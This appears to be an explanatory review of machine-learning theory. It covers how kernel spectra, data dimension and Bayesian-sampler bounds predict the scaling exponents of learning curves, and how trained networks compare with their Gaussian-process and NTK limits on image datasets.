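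The standard guarantees don't match these values of β. If the target is only known to have a bounded slope, the best guarantee is β = 1/d, where d is the number of input dimensions, which is about 0.001 for 784 pixels. If the target is in the kernel's RKHS (the functions with finite norm under the kernel), the guarantee is β = 1/2 in any dimension, but the target has to be smoother as d grows to be in the RKHS.

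To study the cases in between, Spigler and colleagues drew the target from a Gaussian process with one kernel, the "teacher", and learned it with another, the "student". The smoother a kernel is, the faster its Fourier transform falls at high frequencies. Suppose that it falls as w^(−α_T) for the teacher and as w^(−α_S) for the student, where w is the frequency. For training inputs on a regular grid and zero ridge, they proved that

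β = min(α_T − d, 2α_S)/d

This is the earlier result β = min(b − 1, 2a) in another form. About w^d waves have a frequency below w, so mode i has a frequency of about i^(1/d), which gives a = α_S/d and b = α_T/d. The proof relies on the grid but does not assume that the eigenfunctions are Gaussian. For random points on a sphere, the only evidence is from simulations, where the exponents approached the formula as n grew. When teacher and student are both Laplace kernels, β = 1/d, so learning is very slow in high dimensions.

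Unless the student's kernel is the limiting factor, the formula also implies that the target has roughly s = βd/2 continuous derivatives. If d is the number of pixel values, s is over 150 for both datasets, which is hard to believe of a yes-or-no label. Spigler and colleagues attribute this to real images occupying only a small part of pixel space. They therefore estimated d from the distance between nearest neighbours in random subsets of n images, which shrinks as n^(−1/d) in d dimensions.

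| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured β | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| β predicted from the kernel's modes | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Pixel values per image | 784 | 3,072 |
| Dimension from nearest-neighbour distances | 15 | 35 |
| Implied derivatives s, using pixel values | 157 | 154 |
| Implied derivatives s, using the lower dimension | 3 | 1.75 |

The lower dimensions make s plausible, but dimension alone does not determine β. At the same smoothness, going from 15 to 35 dimensions would divide β by 2.3, but the measured exponents differ by a factor of four.

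The predictions in the second row come from the target coefficients. Spigler and colleagues measured these on many images, using the same kind of diagonalization as Bordelon and colleagues, and summed the squared coefficients beyond the nth. This gave b = 1.36 for MNIST and 1.07 for CIFAR-10, and β = b − 1. The CIFAR-10 prediction is off by only 0.03, but that matters for extrapolation when β is this small. Halving the error takes about 1,000 times the data at β = 0.1 and about 20,000 times at β = 0.07.

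### The dimension of the data and the kernel's spectrum

In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) gave a more general account based on the dimension of the data, with two regimes. When a model has far fewer parameters than training examples, its error approaches a limiting value with exponent β = 1, whatever the dataset. When the model is large enough to fit every example, its error depends on the gaps between examples, and therefore on the data's dimension. Kernel regression with zero ridge is in the second regime.

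The gap between neighbouring examples is ε ∝ n^(−1/d). If the learned function matches a smooth target at the training points and approximates it between them as well as linear interpolation would, its error there is of order ε². The squared error is then of order ε⁴ ∝ n^(−4/d), so β = 4/d. *Precision Machine Learning* explains the same exponent for the number of parameters. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so adding parameters divides the input space into smaller cells, each with its own linear fit.

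If a kernel has t continuous derivatives on a d-dimensional set of inputs, its eigenvalues fall at least as fast as i^(−(1 + t/d)). Bahri and colleagues assume that they fall at this rate and that the target is a random combination of the kernel's features. The second assumption makes b = a, as in Sollich and Halees's setting, so β = a − 1 = t/d. Higher-dimensional data therefore give a flatter spectrum and a smaller β.

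The prediction works well when both assumptions hold. Bahri and colleagues tested random ReLU features on shrunken MNIST digits, with targets built from the same features, and the exponents matched those predicted from the spectrum. They also trained ordinary two-hidden-layer networks to imitate other random networks on inputs of dimension d, with d from two to nine, and the exponents were close to 4/d. For convolutional networks on standard image datasets, they call the relationship with dimension "less clear".

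Some of their experiments suggest that the inputs matter more than the labels. Merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into broader categories left a trained network's exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the CIFAR-10 images changed it strongly. But for kernels the labels clearly matter. The error of fixed kernels fell much more slowly on the true CIFAR-10 labels than on targets built from the kernel's own features. The real target coefficients were in line with b = a only for an infinitely wide convolutional network and for features taken from a trained network. In the other cases, more of the target lay in weak modes than the spectrum alone would suggest. The eigenvalues alone therefore don't determine β, so one also has to measure the coefficients, as Spigler and colleagues did.

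### Cases where the exponent is wrong

Tomasini, Sclocchi and Wyart (2022), in *Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression*, found a simple case in which even the measured coefficients give the wrong exponent. The learner uses a Laplace kernel and zero ridge, and the label is the sign of one coordinate, x₁. Examples become rare near the boundary, with a density proportional to |x₁|^χ, so a larger χ separates the classes more cleanly.

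In one dimension, with a very wide kernel, the learned function is −1 or 1 everywhere except between the two training points on either side of the boundary, where it is a straight line. A new example lands in this gap with probability about 1/n, so β = 1 for every χ. The learning-curve equations instead give β = 2(1 + χ)/(2 + χ), which is 4/3 for χ = 1. They assume that different training sets of the same size produce nearly the same function, but here the function near the boundary depends on the positions of two points, and more data does not average this out. The eigenfunctions are also far from independent, since they all become large near the boundary.

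A ridge makes the learner average over more points, and the equations work again once δ is well above a threshold proportional to n^(−1/(d+χ)). More dimensions also help. By a non-rigorous argument that agreed with simulations, the true and predicted exponents at zero ridge are

true β = (1 + χ)/(d + χ)

predicted β = (1 + 1/d)(1 + χ)/(1 + d + χ)

For χ = 1, the two formulas give 0.67 and 0.75 in two dimensions, and 0.182 and 0.183 in ten. Tomasini and colleagues found that d = 35 and χ = 1.5 fit the errors on CIFAR-10 well, and with these values both formulas give about 0.07. The failure is therefore negligible for these images and doesn't explain the gap between the predicted 0.07 and the measured 0.1.

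Noise is a more practical problem for extrapolation because it can lower the exponent as n grows. When it does, a power law fitted to the early part of the curve predicts too low an error at larger n. Cui, Loureiro and colleagues observed this change from the noiseless to the noisy exponent on real datasets in *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression* (2021). *Error Scaling Laws for Kernel Classification under Source and Capacity Conditions* (2022) reports both rates for a kernel classifier on MNIST.

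The Gaussian assumption seems to cause little error in most tests. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, solved a model with Gaussian features and found that it captured the learning curves of a broad range of realistic datasets. It worked for random features and for features taken from trained networks, provided these stayed fixed while the final predictor was trained on them.

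### A formula for the modes

Diagonalizing a kernel on thousands of images gives a long list of numbers, but doesn't reveal what the eigenfunctions are. *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull et al., 2025) proposes an explicit formula for both the eigenvalues and the eigenfunctions, called the *Hermite eigenstructure ansatz*. An ansatz is an educated guess at the form of a solution. The formula covers kernels whose values don't change when all inputs are rotated together, including the Gaussian and Laplace kernels and the NNGP and NTK of fully connected networks.

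The formula for the eigenvalues is

λ_α = c_|α| · γ₁^(α₁) · γ₂^(α₂) · … · γ_d^(α_d)

- γ_i is the variance of the data along the ith principal component. The principal components are uncorrelated directions in the input space, sorted by how much the data vary along them.
- α = (α₁, …, α_d) is a list of whole numbers that labels the mode. The corresponding eigenfunction is a polynomial of degree α_i in the ith component.
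- |α| is the sum of these numbers, and so the total degree of the polynomial.
- c_ℓ is the strength of the kernel at degree ℓ. On a sphere whose radius r is the typical length of an input, the kernel depends only on x · x′, and the c_ℓ are the coefficients in K(x, x′) = Σ_ℓ (c_ℓ/ℓ!)(x · x′)^ℓ.

Each eigenfunction is a product of Hermite polynomials, one for each component. If z is the component divided by its standard deviation, the first three polynomials are 1, z and (z² − 1)/√2. They are uncorrelated when z is normally distributed. All these kernels share the same eigenfunctions and differ only in the numbers c_ℓ, which set how strongly they weight each degree.

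One example has Gaussian data in two dimensions, with variances γ₁ = 1 and γ₂ = 0.05, and a Gaussian kernel with σ² = 10. For this kernel, c_ℓ = e^(−r²/σ²)/σ^(2ℓ). Since r² = 1.05, c₀ is 0.90, and c_ℓ falls by a factor of 10 with each further degree. The linear mode in the first component has α = (1, 0) and eigenvalue 0.090 × 1 = 0.090. The linear mode in the second has α = (0, 1) and eigenvalue 0.090 × 0.05 = 0.0045. The last column of the table comes from the exact solution for the Gaussian case, which Huaiyu Zhu and colleagues found in 1997.

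| α | Eigenfunction | λ from the formula | Exact λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| (1, 0) | z₁ | 0.090 | 0.077 |
| (2, 0) | (z₁² − 1)/√2 | 0.0090 | 0.0064 |
| (0, 1) | z₂ | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |
| (3, 0) | (z₁³ − 3z₁)/√6 | 0.00090 | 0.00054 |
| (1, 1) | z₁z₂ | 0.00045 | 0.00038 |

The kernel learns a quadratic function of the first component before a linear function of the second. With uniform data on a sphere, the order depends only on the degree, but photographs vary far more in some directions than others, so the order mixes modes of different degrees. The formula overestimates the cubic eigenvalue by about two thirds here, but predicts the order correctly. Karkada and colleagues proved that for Gaussian data the formula becomes exact as the Gaussian kernel gets wider. They proved the same for kernels that depend only on x · x′, as c_ℓ falls more steeply with the degree.

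The Hermite polynomials appear because a wide kernel gives each power of x much less weight than the one before. In one dimension, the strongest eigenfunction is almost constant, and the next is almost proportional to x. The third should contain x², but x² is correlated with the constant function, and eigenfunctions must be uncorrelated. Removing the overlap leaves x² − 1 for data of variance 1, which is the second Hermite polynomial up to a factor.

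### From the covariance to a learning curve

The learning-curve equations also require the target coefficients. Karkada and colleagues evaluated 30,000 Hermite polynomials on 80,000 labelled images and projected the labels onto them. On real images the polynomials overlap slightly, so a direct projection counts some of the target more than once. To correct for this, the researchers went through the polynomials in order of degree and removed each one's overlap with the earlier ones. The resulting coefficients don't depend on the kernel, so the same measurement can be used for every kernel.

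The tests used three datasets: CIFAR-5m, with over five million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10; SVHN, with over 600,000 house-number digits from street photographs; and ImageNet, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. The classification tasks included telling vehicles from animals and prime from composite digits. The predicted curves closely followed the measured curves for kernel regression with a ridge of 0.001. On ImageNet, the targets were individual polynomials, and the theory predicted how many examples a Laplace kernel needs to halve the error, including the constant factor that an exponent leaves out.

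Karkada and colleagues also tried two alternatives on one of these tasks. Predictions from diagonalizing a 25,000 × 25,000 kernel matrix got worse as the training set approached 25,000 images, because a finite matrix distorts the weak modes. Assuming that the data vary equally in every direction gave a badly wrong curve.

The "raw data statistics" of the title include the labels. The covariance is enough when the target has a known polynomial form, but for real labels, Karkada and colleagues estimated the coefficients from 80,000 labelled images. They expect such an estimate to support predictions only for training sets up to about that size. The method therefore explains a kernel's learning curve in terms of the data, but can't forecast it from a small pilot study.

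### When the formula fails

Karkada and colleagues identify three conditions for success, and usually the formula failed when they broke one of them.

The formula requires the kernel's strengths to fall quickly with degree, so that c_ℓ is much larger than γ₁c_(ℓ+1). In the two-dimensional example, the ratio is ten. Narrowing a Gaussian kernel to a width of about 1, on data whose largest variance was 0.83, made the formula wrongly predict that the high-degree modes dominate.

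Kernels with a cusp, such as the Laplace kernel and the ReLU NTK, also need inputs of nearly equal length, because the formula uses the kernel's values only on a sphere. The lengths are nearly equal when the variance is spread over many components. The Gaussian kernel doesn't need this spread. Karkada and colleagues measure the spread by (Σγ_i)²/Σγ_i², which differs from the nearest-neighbour dimension above. A value of about 20 was usually enough for the Laplace kernel, but unprocessed CIFAR-5m images reach only about 9. For the kernels with a cusp, they therefore made the variances more equal and usually rescaled every image to the same length, for both the prediction and the regression. Without the rescaling, the Laplace predictions for real labels were poor. They also had to cut off the list of modes, usually between degrees 5 and 10, because the predicted eigenvalues for these kernels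 eventually grow without limit.

Finally, the data must be "Gaussian enough". The leading principal components of CIFAR-10 are fairly close to Gaussian, those of SVHN less so, those of MNIST still less, and those of a table of mushroom characteristics not at all. With 8,000 samples from each dataset, the match between predicted and actual modes worsened in the same order. For the mushroom data, the predictions captured only the rough trend of the eigenvalues. Nobody has yet defined "Gaussian enough" precisely, so each new dataset has to be tested. Bordelon and colleagues and Spigler and colleagues got good results on MNIST by diagonalizing the kernel, which suggests that the error there comes from the formula for the modes, not from the learning-curve equations.

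### Networks that learn features follow the same order

Karkada and colleagues then trained fully connected ReLU networks in the μP scaling, where features change during training. Each network learned a single Hermite polynomial, on Gaussian data or CIFAR-5m images, with fresh examples at every step. The first layer's weights grew mainly along the components that appeared in the target, which confirmed that the networks were learning features. The researchers recorded the training time (steps times learning rate) needed for the squared error to fall to 0.1.

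The kernel's eigenvalues predicted training time well, even though the kernel changed during training. In the ordinary rich regime, training time was proportional to λ^(−1/2), where λ is the eigenvalue that the formula gives for the NTK. Width, depth, learning rate, batch size and data covariance didn't affect the exponent, but the richness of training did. The exponent was −1 in the lazy regime, as kernel theory predicts, and about −0.4 in an extremely rich regime, though this last value may depend on the settings. A polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller therefore takes 100 times as long to learn in the lazy regime, but only 10 times as long in the ordinary rich regime.

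Both regimes learn the polynomials in the same order but at different relative speeds, and the exponents depend on those speeds. Suppose again that λ_i ∝ i^(−a) and v_i² ∝ i^(−b), and that mode i takes time proportional to λ_i^(−p) to learn. After time T, the learner has learned the modes up to roughly number T^(1/(ap)), and the error from the remaining modes falls as T^(−(b−1)/(ap)). With a = 2 and b = 1.3, the exponent in training time is 0.15 for p = 1 and 0.30 for p = 1/2. This calculation assumes that a network learns the parts of a mixed target independently, which experiments on single polynomials can't confirm.

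The same reasoning applies to the data exponent β. For a kernel with zero ridge, the boundary between learned and unlearned modes moves in proportion to n. A network that learns features need not follow this rule. If it learned the first n^q modes from n examples, in the same order as the kernel, β would be q(b − 1) instead of b − 1. The learning order gives no information about q, and neither does the training time, because a larger batch gives the network more examples in the same number of steps, and Karkada and colleagues found the same power of λ when they changed the batch size.

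## Can a Gaussian process predict the learning curves of ordinary trained networks?

Gaussian processes can roughly predict the learning curves of ordinary trained networks on small image datasets, even though these networks are free to change their features. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, trained 19 standard architectures on five datasets and found that the slopes of their learning curves correlated strongly with slopes calculated from the matching NNGPs. The calculation starts from the probability that a network with random weights gets every training label right, rather than from eigenvalues, and a theorem links this probability to the error on new examples. But the theorem is about networks drawn at random, so it applies to trained networks only if gradient descent behaves much like random drawing.

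### A bound from random networks

For a yes-or-no classification task without label noise, the *marginal likelihood* P(S) is the probability that a network with all its weights drawn at random correctly labels all n examples in the training set S. For a learner that flips a coin for every label, P(S) is 2^(−n), or about 10^(−301) for 1,000 examples. If the architecture tends to produce functions that resemble the target, P(S) is still tiny but vastly larger.

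Now imagine drawing random networks until one of them fits the whole training set, and keeping that one. This procedure is a *Bayesian sampler*: it picks each function with its probability under the random weights, given that the function fits the data. Let ε be the error of the chosen network on new examples. Valle-Pérez and Louis proved that

−ln(1 − ε) < [−ln P(S) + ln n + ln(1/p) + ln(1/q)] / (n − 1)

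with probability at least 1 − p over the choice of training set, and at least 1 − q over the choice of network. When ε is small, the left-hand side is close to ε itself.

A counting argument gives the main term. A function with error ε labels n random examples correctly with probability (1 − ε)^n. The probability that a random network has an error of at least ε and still fits the training set is therefore at most (1 − ε)^n, averaged over training sets. A random network fits the training set with probability P(S). If P(S) is much larger than (1 − ε)^n, almost all the networks that fit must have an error below ε. Setting the two quantities equal gives −ln(1 − ε) = −ln P(S)/n. The other logarithms in the bound allow for an unlucky training set or an unlucky network. For the coin-flipper, the main term correctly gives an error of 50%.

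Estimating P(S) by trial and error is infeasible for most training sets. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) draws random networks until enough of them fit the training set and counts the draws, but it uses only a few examples. Valle-Pérez and Louis instead used the NNGP, under which P(S) is the probability that n jointly Gaussian outputs all have the right sign. This probability has no simple formula, so they approximated it by *expectation propagation*, which replaces each sign condition with a Gaussian factor and adjusts the factors in turn until they are consistent. For the more complicated architectures, they also had to estimate the kernel by averaging over many random networks.

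The calculation needs only the training inputs and their labels, whereas the eigenvalue method needs a larger sample.

### From the bound to an exponent

Suppose that the Bayesian sampler's error falls as b·n^(−β), with β between 0 and 1. The size of P(S) then follows in four steps.

1. To fit n + 1 examples, a random network must fit the first n and then also get the next one right. So P(S) shrinks by a factor 1 − e, where e is the probability that a network that fits the first n examples gets the next one wrong. The average of e is the sampler's error at n.
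2. Taking logarithms, each new example adds −ln(1 − e) to −ln P(S). This is about e when e is small.
3. Adding up all the examples, −ln P(S) is approximately the sum of the errors at 0, 1, 2, … examples, or the area under the learning curve. For a power law this area is b·n^(1−β)/(1 − β).
4. Dividing by n gives b·n^(−β)/(1 − β), which is the error itself divided by 1 − β.

The bound therefore falls with the same exponent as the error, but is larger by a constant factor of 1/(1 − β). Step 2 needs care because −ln(1 − e) is much larger than e when e is close to 1. Valle-Pérez and Louis assume that e never exceeds some fixed value below 1. If most of the sampler's errors are on a few inputs that it almost always gets wrong, the constant factor can be larger, but the exponent is still β.

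For β = 0.3, ten times the data should multiply −ln P(S) by 10^0.7, or about 5. The bound divides −ln P(S) by the number of examples, so it halves, as does the error. The table starts from an error of 10% at 1,000 examples and uses p = q = 0.05.

| n | Error | −ln P(S) | −ln P(S)/n | Upper limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0% | 143 | 0.143 | 14.4% |
| 10,000 | 5.0% | 716 | 0.072 | 7.1% |
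| 100,000 | 2.5% | 3,588 | 0.036 | 3.5% |

The theorem lets us read the Bayesian sampler's exponent off the training data, but it doesn't explain why the error follows a power law or why β has the value it does. It also sets only an upper limit on the error. In this example, a trained network with β = 0.4 would have errors of 10%, 4.0% and 1.6%, all below the limits in the last column. So even if the bound held for trained networks, feature learning could make their curves steeper without violating it, though experiments would have to show whether it does.

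### Nineteen architectures on five datasets

Valle-Pérez and Louis ran over 1,000 experiments on architectures including fully connected networks, simple convolutional networks, and larger designs such as VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNetV2. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). To make each task binary, they gave one label to the first half of the classes and the other to the second half.

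They trained the networks with Adam on cross-entropy loss, using batches of 32 or 256 images, and stopped as soon as a network classified every training image correctly. Most results are averages over eight runs, each with new weights and a new training sample. The learning curves cover a range of training-set sizes, including 4,000 and 15,000 images. Separate tests used 1,000 images to compare types of pooling, 10,000 to study corrupted labels and 15,000 to compare architectures. Some architectures are missing at the larger sizes because they required too much computation.

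The measured exponents clustered by dataset, as in the work of Hestness and colleagues, with smaller but statistically significant differences between architectures. The researchers then estimated each exponent from the bound in two ways. The first fitted a straight line to the bound on logarithmic axes. The second assumed that the bound is 1/(1 − β) times the error, so the exponent β is 1 minus the ratio of error to bound. Both estimates correlated well with the measured exponents, though the second is not a pure prediction because it requires the test error.

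The bound also correctly rose with the fraction of corrupted labels. It usually ranked the datasets correctly once the training sets were large enough, and it correctly ranked three versions of a convolutional network by error, with average pooling best, max pooling next and no pooling worst. For a fully connected network on EMNIST, it reproduced a sudden drop in error between 4,000 and 15,000 images, but for other architectures it usually captured only the overall slope.

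The correlation is limited evidence. If the exponents form five clusters, most of the correlation comes from differences between the five datasets, and any reasonable measure of a dataset's difficulty might produce some of it. Predicting differences between architectures on the same dataset is a harder test. The best evidence here comes from the fully connected network, whose exponents on MNIST and KMNIST were far from those of the other architectures. The bound's exponents for this network were also outliers. Valle-Pérez and Louis could not explain the deviation, so they are unlikely to have built it into the method.

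There are also more specific problems:

- On CIFAR-10, the most complex of the five datasets, the measured curves strayed from a power law at batch size 32. At batch size 256 they were straighter and agreed better with the bound. The bound takes no account of batch size, so it can't explain the difference.
- The exponents from the straight-line fits were correlated with the measured ones but not equal to them. Valle-Pérez and Louis mostly blame expectation propagation, whose error seems to grow as a power of n and would therefore change the slope.
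- The calculation takes time proportional to n³, so ten times the data requires 1,000 times the computation. They put the practical limit at about 100,000 examples.
- An infinite-width kernel can't show how the error depends on width, and the method covers only two-class problems without label noise.

The result is still a success for a theory without feature learning. Many of these networks were far from the very wide, lazily trained networks on which Bordelon and colleagues tested their equations, and nobody tuned the calculation to the networks' learning curves. But the result supports only a claim about relative exponents on easy tasks with small training sets, not a forecast of the error at ten times the data, which depends on the absolute exponent.

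### Does gradient descent act like a Bayesian sampler?

Practitioners train networks with gradient descent, not by drawing random weights until some fit the data. Valle-Pérez and Louis justified the comparison with a separate study, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, in which Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) tested whether gradient descent finds each function about as often as random drawing would.

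Mingard and colleagues made functions countable by identifying each one with the labels it gives to a fixed set of 100 test images. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible labellings. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 MNIST images, labelled odd or even, and repeated the training a million times from new random weights. They then conditioned the matching NNGP on the same training data and drew a million labellings from it.

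Most of the probability was in the same few labellings for the trained networks and the GP. A few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of each. The 913 labellings that appeared in both samples made up 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the GP's draws. A labelling's probability under training typically differed from its probability under the GP by less than a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the GP. Other optimizers gave similar results. So did convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, an LSTM on 45,000 film reviews and a fully connected network on a small set of radar measurements, although the agreement was looser in some of these tests.

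Methods with nearly the same average error can evidently make rather different mistakes. On MNIST, the NTK had an average error of 1.69%, close to the other two, but it missed the labellings produced by about a third of the trained networks. The NNGP missed those produced by only 2.3%, though the two tests used different numbers of samples. This comparison is awkward for the usual view that the NTK describes gradient descent and the NNGP doesn't.

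Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture supplies most of a network's preference for functions that generalize, and that the optimizer makes only second-order changes. Those changes can still matter for a learning curve. The trained networks' error on MNIST was 17% higher than the GP's. If the two errors were equal at 1,000 examples and the networks' error was 17% higher at 10,000, the exponents would differ by about 0.07, which is as large as the entire exponent that Spigler and colleagues predicted for CIFAR-10 from the kernel's modes. The two methods share an exponent only if the ratio of their errors stays constant as n grows, and agreement at a single n doesn't test this. Mingard and colleagues did vary the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images, and the probabilities agreed more closely with more data. This is encouraging, but it covers only MNIST and little more than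 a factor of ten in n.

Later work mostly supports a weaker version of the hypothesis. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) compares Bayesian calculations with trained networks while varying the size of the initial weights, which controls how complicated a typical random network is. The calculations capture the main behaviour, including how error changes on MNIST and CIFAR-10, though tuning the optimizer can cause smaller deviations. *Neural Redshift* (2024) also attributes much of a network's preference for simple functions to its architecture, but calls the evidence for Bayesian sampling preliminary.

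Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think the literal hypothesis is probably false for real networks. Suppose the loss near its minimum is shaped like a long valley, steep across and gentle along its length, and training starts from a round cloud of random weights. Gradient descent squeezes the cloud exponentially faster across the valley than along it, and the squeezed cloud generally doesn't have the shape of the Bayesian distribution. Random noise in the training steps could correct this if equally strong in all directions, but in practice it is stronger in the steep ones. They do endorse the weaker claim that the chance of ending up in a given low-loss region is proportional to the region's volume, weighted by the distribution of initial weights.

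Scherlis and Belrose trained one network on CIFAR-10 normally and another with an extra loss term that encouraged mistakes on a separate set of images. Both reached a low training loss, but the second did worse on new images and occupied a smaller volume, as the hypothesis implies. The comparison didn't measure exponents, and they don't know how close their volume estimates are to the true values. Hennick and De Baerdemacker reach a similar compromise through theory in *Almost Bayesian*. They find that, with reasonable settings, the distribution of weights late in training is locally a *tempered* Bayesian one, in which the data count for more or less than in the standard formula, with a correction for regions that are hard to reach. They still describe the general relationship as a long-standing open question.

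The NNGP describes Bayesian sampling of an infinitely wide network, so even perfect Bayesian sampling would not make a network of ordinary width a Gaussian process. At ordinary width, the sampler can favour some hidden layers over others. The bound still holds, but with a different P(S). Arguing from the NNGP to a trained network therefore takes two separate steps, from infinite to finite width and from random sampling to gradient descent.

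### The dispute over feature learning

Online critics of the Bayesian-sampler results objected that GP models of networks can't learn features. Yang and Hu proved in *Tensor Programs IV* (2021) that hidden neurons stay fixed at infinite width under the standard and NTK scalings, so any neuron that detects cars in such a network must have done so by chance from the beginning. The critics reasoned that if gradient descent behaved like random drawing, wide networks would learn no useful features either, which is hard to reconcile with the success of pretraining. They expected the agreement to hold on simple tasks such as MNIST and to fail on harder ones.

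Mingard replied that this misunderstands the role of the GP, which is to measure how much of the space of weights each function occupies, and that this share is the same however the hidden neurons work. He also offered a different explanation for why networks learn features, which he called a conjecture. A narrow network with random hidden layers can't represent a complicated function by adjusting its output weights alone, so it has to change its hidden layers. A very wide network has enough random features that it doesn't need to. On this view, feature learning lets a network be small but doesn't make it generalize better.

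Mingard's main argument was a thought experiment in which one draws the hidden layers at random, freezes them, and then keeps drawing random output weights until the network fits the training data. He claimed that, on average and at any width, this gives exactly the same distribution of functions as drawing all the weights at random until the network fits, and that feature learning therefore can't be what improves generalization.

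At finite width, the claim depends on whether the hidden layer is redrawn after each failure to fit the data. Suppose there are two equally likely hidden layers, A and B, and random output weights fit the data once in 100 draws with A and once in 10,000 with B. If the hidden layer is redrawn along with the output weights after every failure, 99% of the successful networks have A. If the hidden layer stays frozen until some output weights fit, only half have A. The first procedure is true Bayesian sampling, and it selects features that suit the labels. The distinction disappears at infinite width, where all random hidden layers lead to the same kernel. The thought experiment therefore shows that features don't matter for the NNGP, which both sides accepted, but it doesn't show the same for ordinary networks.

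The defenders' other argument was empirical: nobody had shown that trained networks beat the matching NNGPs consistently and by a wide margin across a broad range of practical tasks. In some comparisons the NNGP did better than the NTK, and in others worse. The defenders also said that practitioners didn't use μP, so its existence didn't prove that large networks learned features in that way. The critics cited gaps between networks and their kernels that grew from 0.5% on MNIST to 13% on CIFAR and 18% on a subset of ImageNet. They added that kernels had rarely been tested on difficult tasks because doing so requires so much computation.

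The two sides mostly agreed on this last point. Mingard accepted that his methods could not reach large architectures and datasets, and proposed random sampling as the null hypothesis for them. He argued that because the architecture explains most of the generalization in small tests, we should assume it does in large ones too until someone finds otherwise. This is a reasonable starting point for research, but it is weak evidence about exponents, because a small difference in slope is hard to see in small tests and becomes a large difference in error with enough data.

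They also agreed about a limit of the simplicity argument. The evidence shows that the functions random networks often produce are simple, but not that all simple functions come up often, and Mingard gave the identity function as a counterexample. A learning curve depends on how often random networks produce the target or something close to it. If they almost never do, P(S) falls quickly as examples arrive, and the area under the sampler's learning curve is large, however short the target's description. Parity, which takes one sentence to define, is an extreme case.

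### What later evidence adds to the dispute

Göring, London and colleagues (2025), including Mingard and Louis, supply evidence on several of these points in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*. They compared trained networks with their NTKs at the same number of examples on CIFAR-10 and on two kinds of artificial target, staircase functions and multi-index functions. A *staircase function* is a sum of products in which later terms build on earlier ones, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. A *multi-index function* depends on only a few directions in the input space.

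On both artificial targets, the networks' errors were orders of magnitude lower than the NTK's once there were more than about 1,000 examples. Networks can therefore greatly outperform a fixed kernel, at least on targets of this kind. The result also counts against the idea that networks need learned features only so that they can be small, because the NTK had enough capacity to fit the training labels and still generalized far worse.

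On CIFAR-10, the learning curves of a wide ResNet and its NTK had similar slopes up to about 10,000 examples. Göring and colleagues attribute the contrast to the initial kernel's strong modes, which contain much of the CIFAR-10 target but much less of the staircase target. The defenders' remark about practical tasks thus remains plausible for small sets of photographs, though later experiments have measured gaps in exponent on other data and with larger training sets.

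The critics' argument also has a weakness, because showing that a network changes its features doesn't prove that a GP will mispredict its error. Göring and colleagues measured how far the empirical NTK moved during training. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the measure didn't distinguish between training on true labels and training on shuffled labels, from which there is nothing general to learn. For a fully connected network on staircase functions, it did distinguish between them, but rescaling the network's output removed the difference and left the test error almost unchanged. The amount of feature learning is therefore a poor guide to how much it helps the network generalize.

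None of this settles whether gradient descent is a Bayesian sampler. The NTK is an infinite-width model, and a finite network found by random drawing might also select the features that a staircase function requires. This is very hard to test directly because a randomly drawn network is so unlikely to fit 1,000 examples. According to Scherlis and Belrose, a 2022 study by Chiang and colleagues compared random drawing with gradient descent in finite networks and found that they generalized similarly, but only on very simple tasks.

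For learning curves, the range of training set sizes matters more than the choice of sampler. The slopes on CIFAR-10 stayed similar until about 10,000 examples, and Valle-Pérez and Louis compared their architectures at 15,000. A GP could match the networks' exponents at such sizes and still miss a steeper part of the curve at larger ones.

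## Where do trained networks gain more from data than their kernels do?

On three image tasks, researchers have measured a clearly larger data exponent for a trained convolutional network than for its own neural tangent kernel (NTK). *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) makes the most careful comparison. On one task, its exponents imply that the network needs about ten times the data to halve its error, while the infinite-width NTK needs about 26 times. The gap persists under moderate changes to the network's width and training, but it disappears at a very low learning rate, and on some tasks the kernel does better than the network. The 2023 journal version, *Empirical Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Learning*, makes the same claims.

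### Three models with the same limit

Most earlier comparisons of networks with their infinite-width kernels measured accuracy at a single training set size, and their results were mixed. Vyas and colleagues argue that a different training set size or learning rate can change which of the two does better. When both errors are small, whether the kernel captures "most" of the network's performance is also subjective. The exponents of the learning curves depend less on these settings. On their main task, the network had no advantage over the infinite NTK on the smallest training sets, so a comparison at those sizes would not have shown the difference.

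The comparison covered three models: an ordinary network, the empirical NTK of that network at initialization, and the infinite-width NTK of the same architecture. The empirical NTK model is linear, so training only adjusts how it combines the network's initial gradients.

For a fair comparison, Vyas and colleagues set up the network and both kernel models so that they would become the same learner at infinite width. They used the NTK scaling for the network, although practitioners normally don't. They trained every model on squared error with labels of 1 and −1, using stochastic gradient descent with the same momentum, batch size and learning rate, which had to be low enough for the kernel models to converge. If the network then has a different exponent from the kernel models, the cause must be something that disappears as the width grows. It can't be the scaling, as it might be in a comparison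 between μP and the NTK.

### Dogs, horses and digits

The main task was to tell dogs from horses in the synthetic images of CIFAR-5m. Vyas and colleagues used a small convolutional network with 64 channels (parallel filters) in its first layer. They repeatedly doubled the training set, from 500 images to 64,000, and recorded each model's error at the best point to stop training. They repeated the comparison on SVHN's photographs of house numbers, labeled by whether the digit was odd or even.

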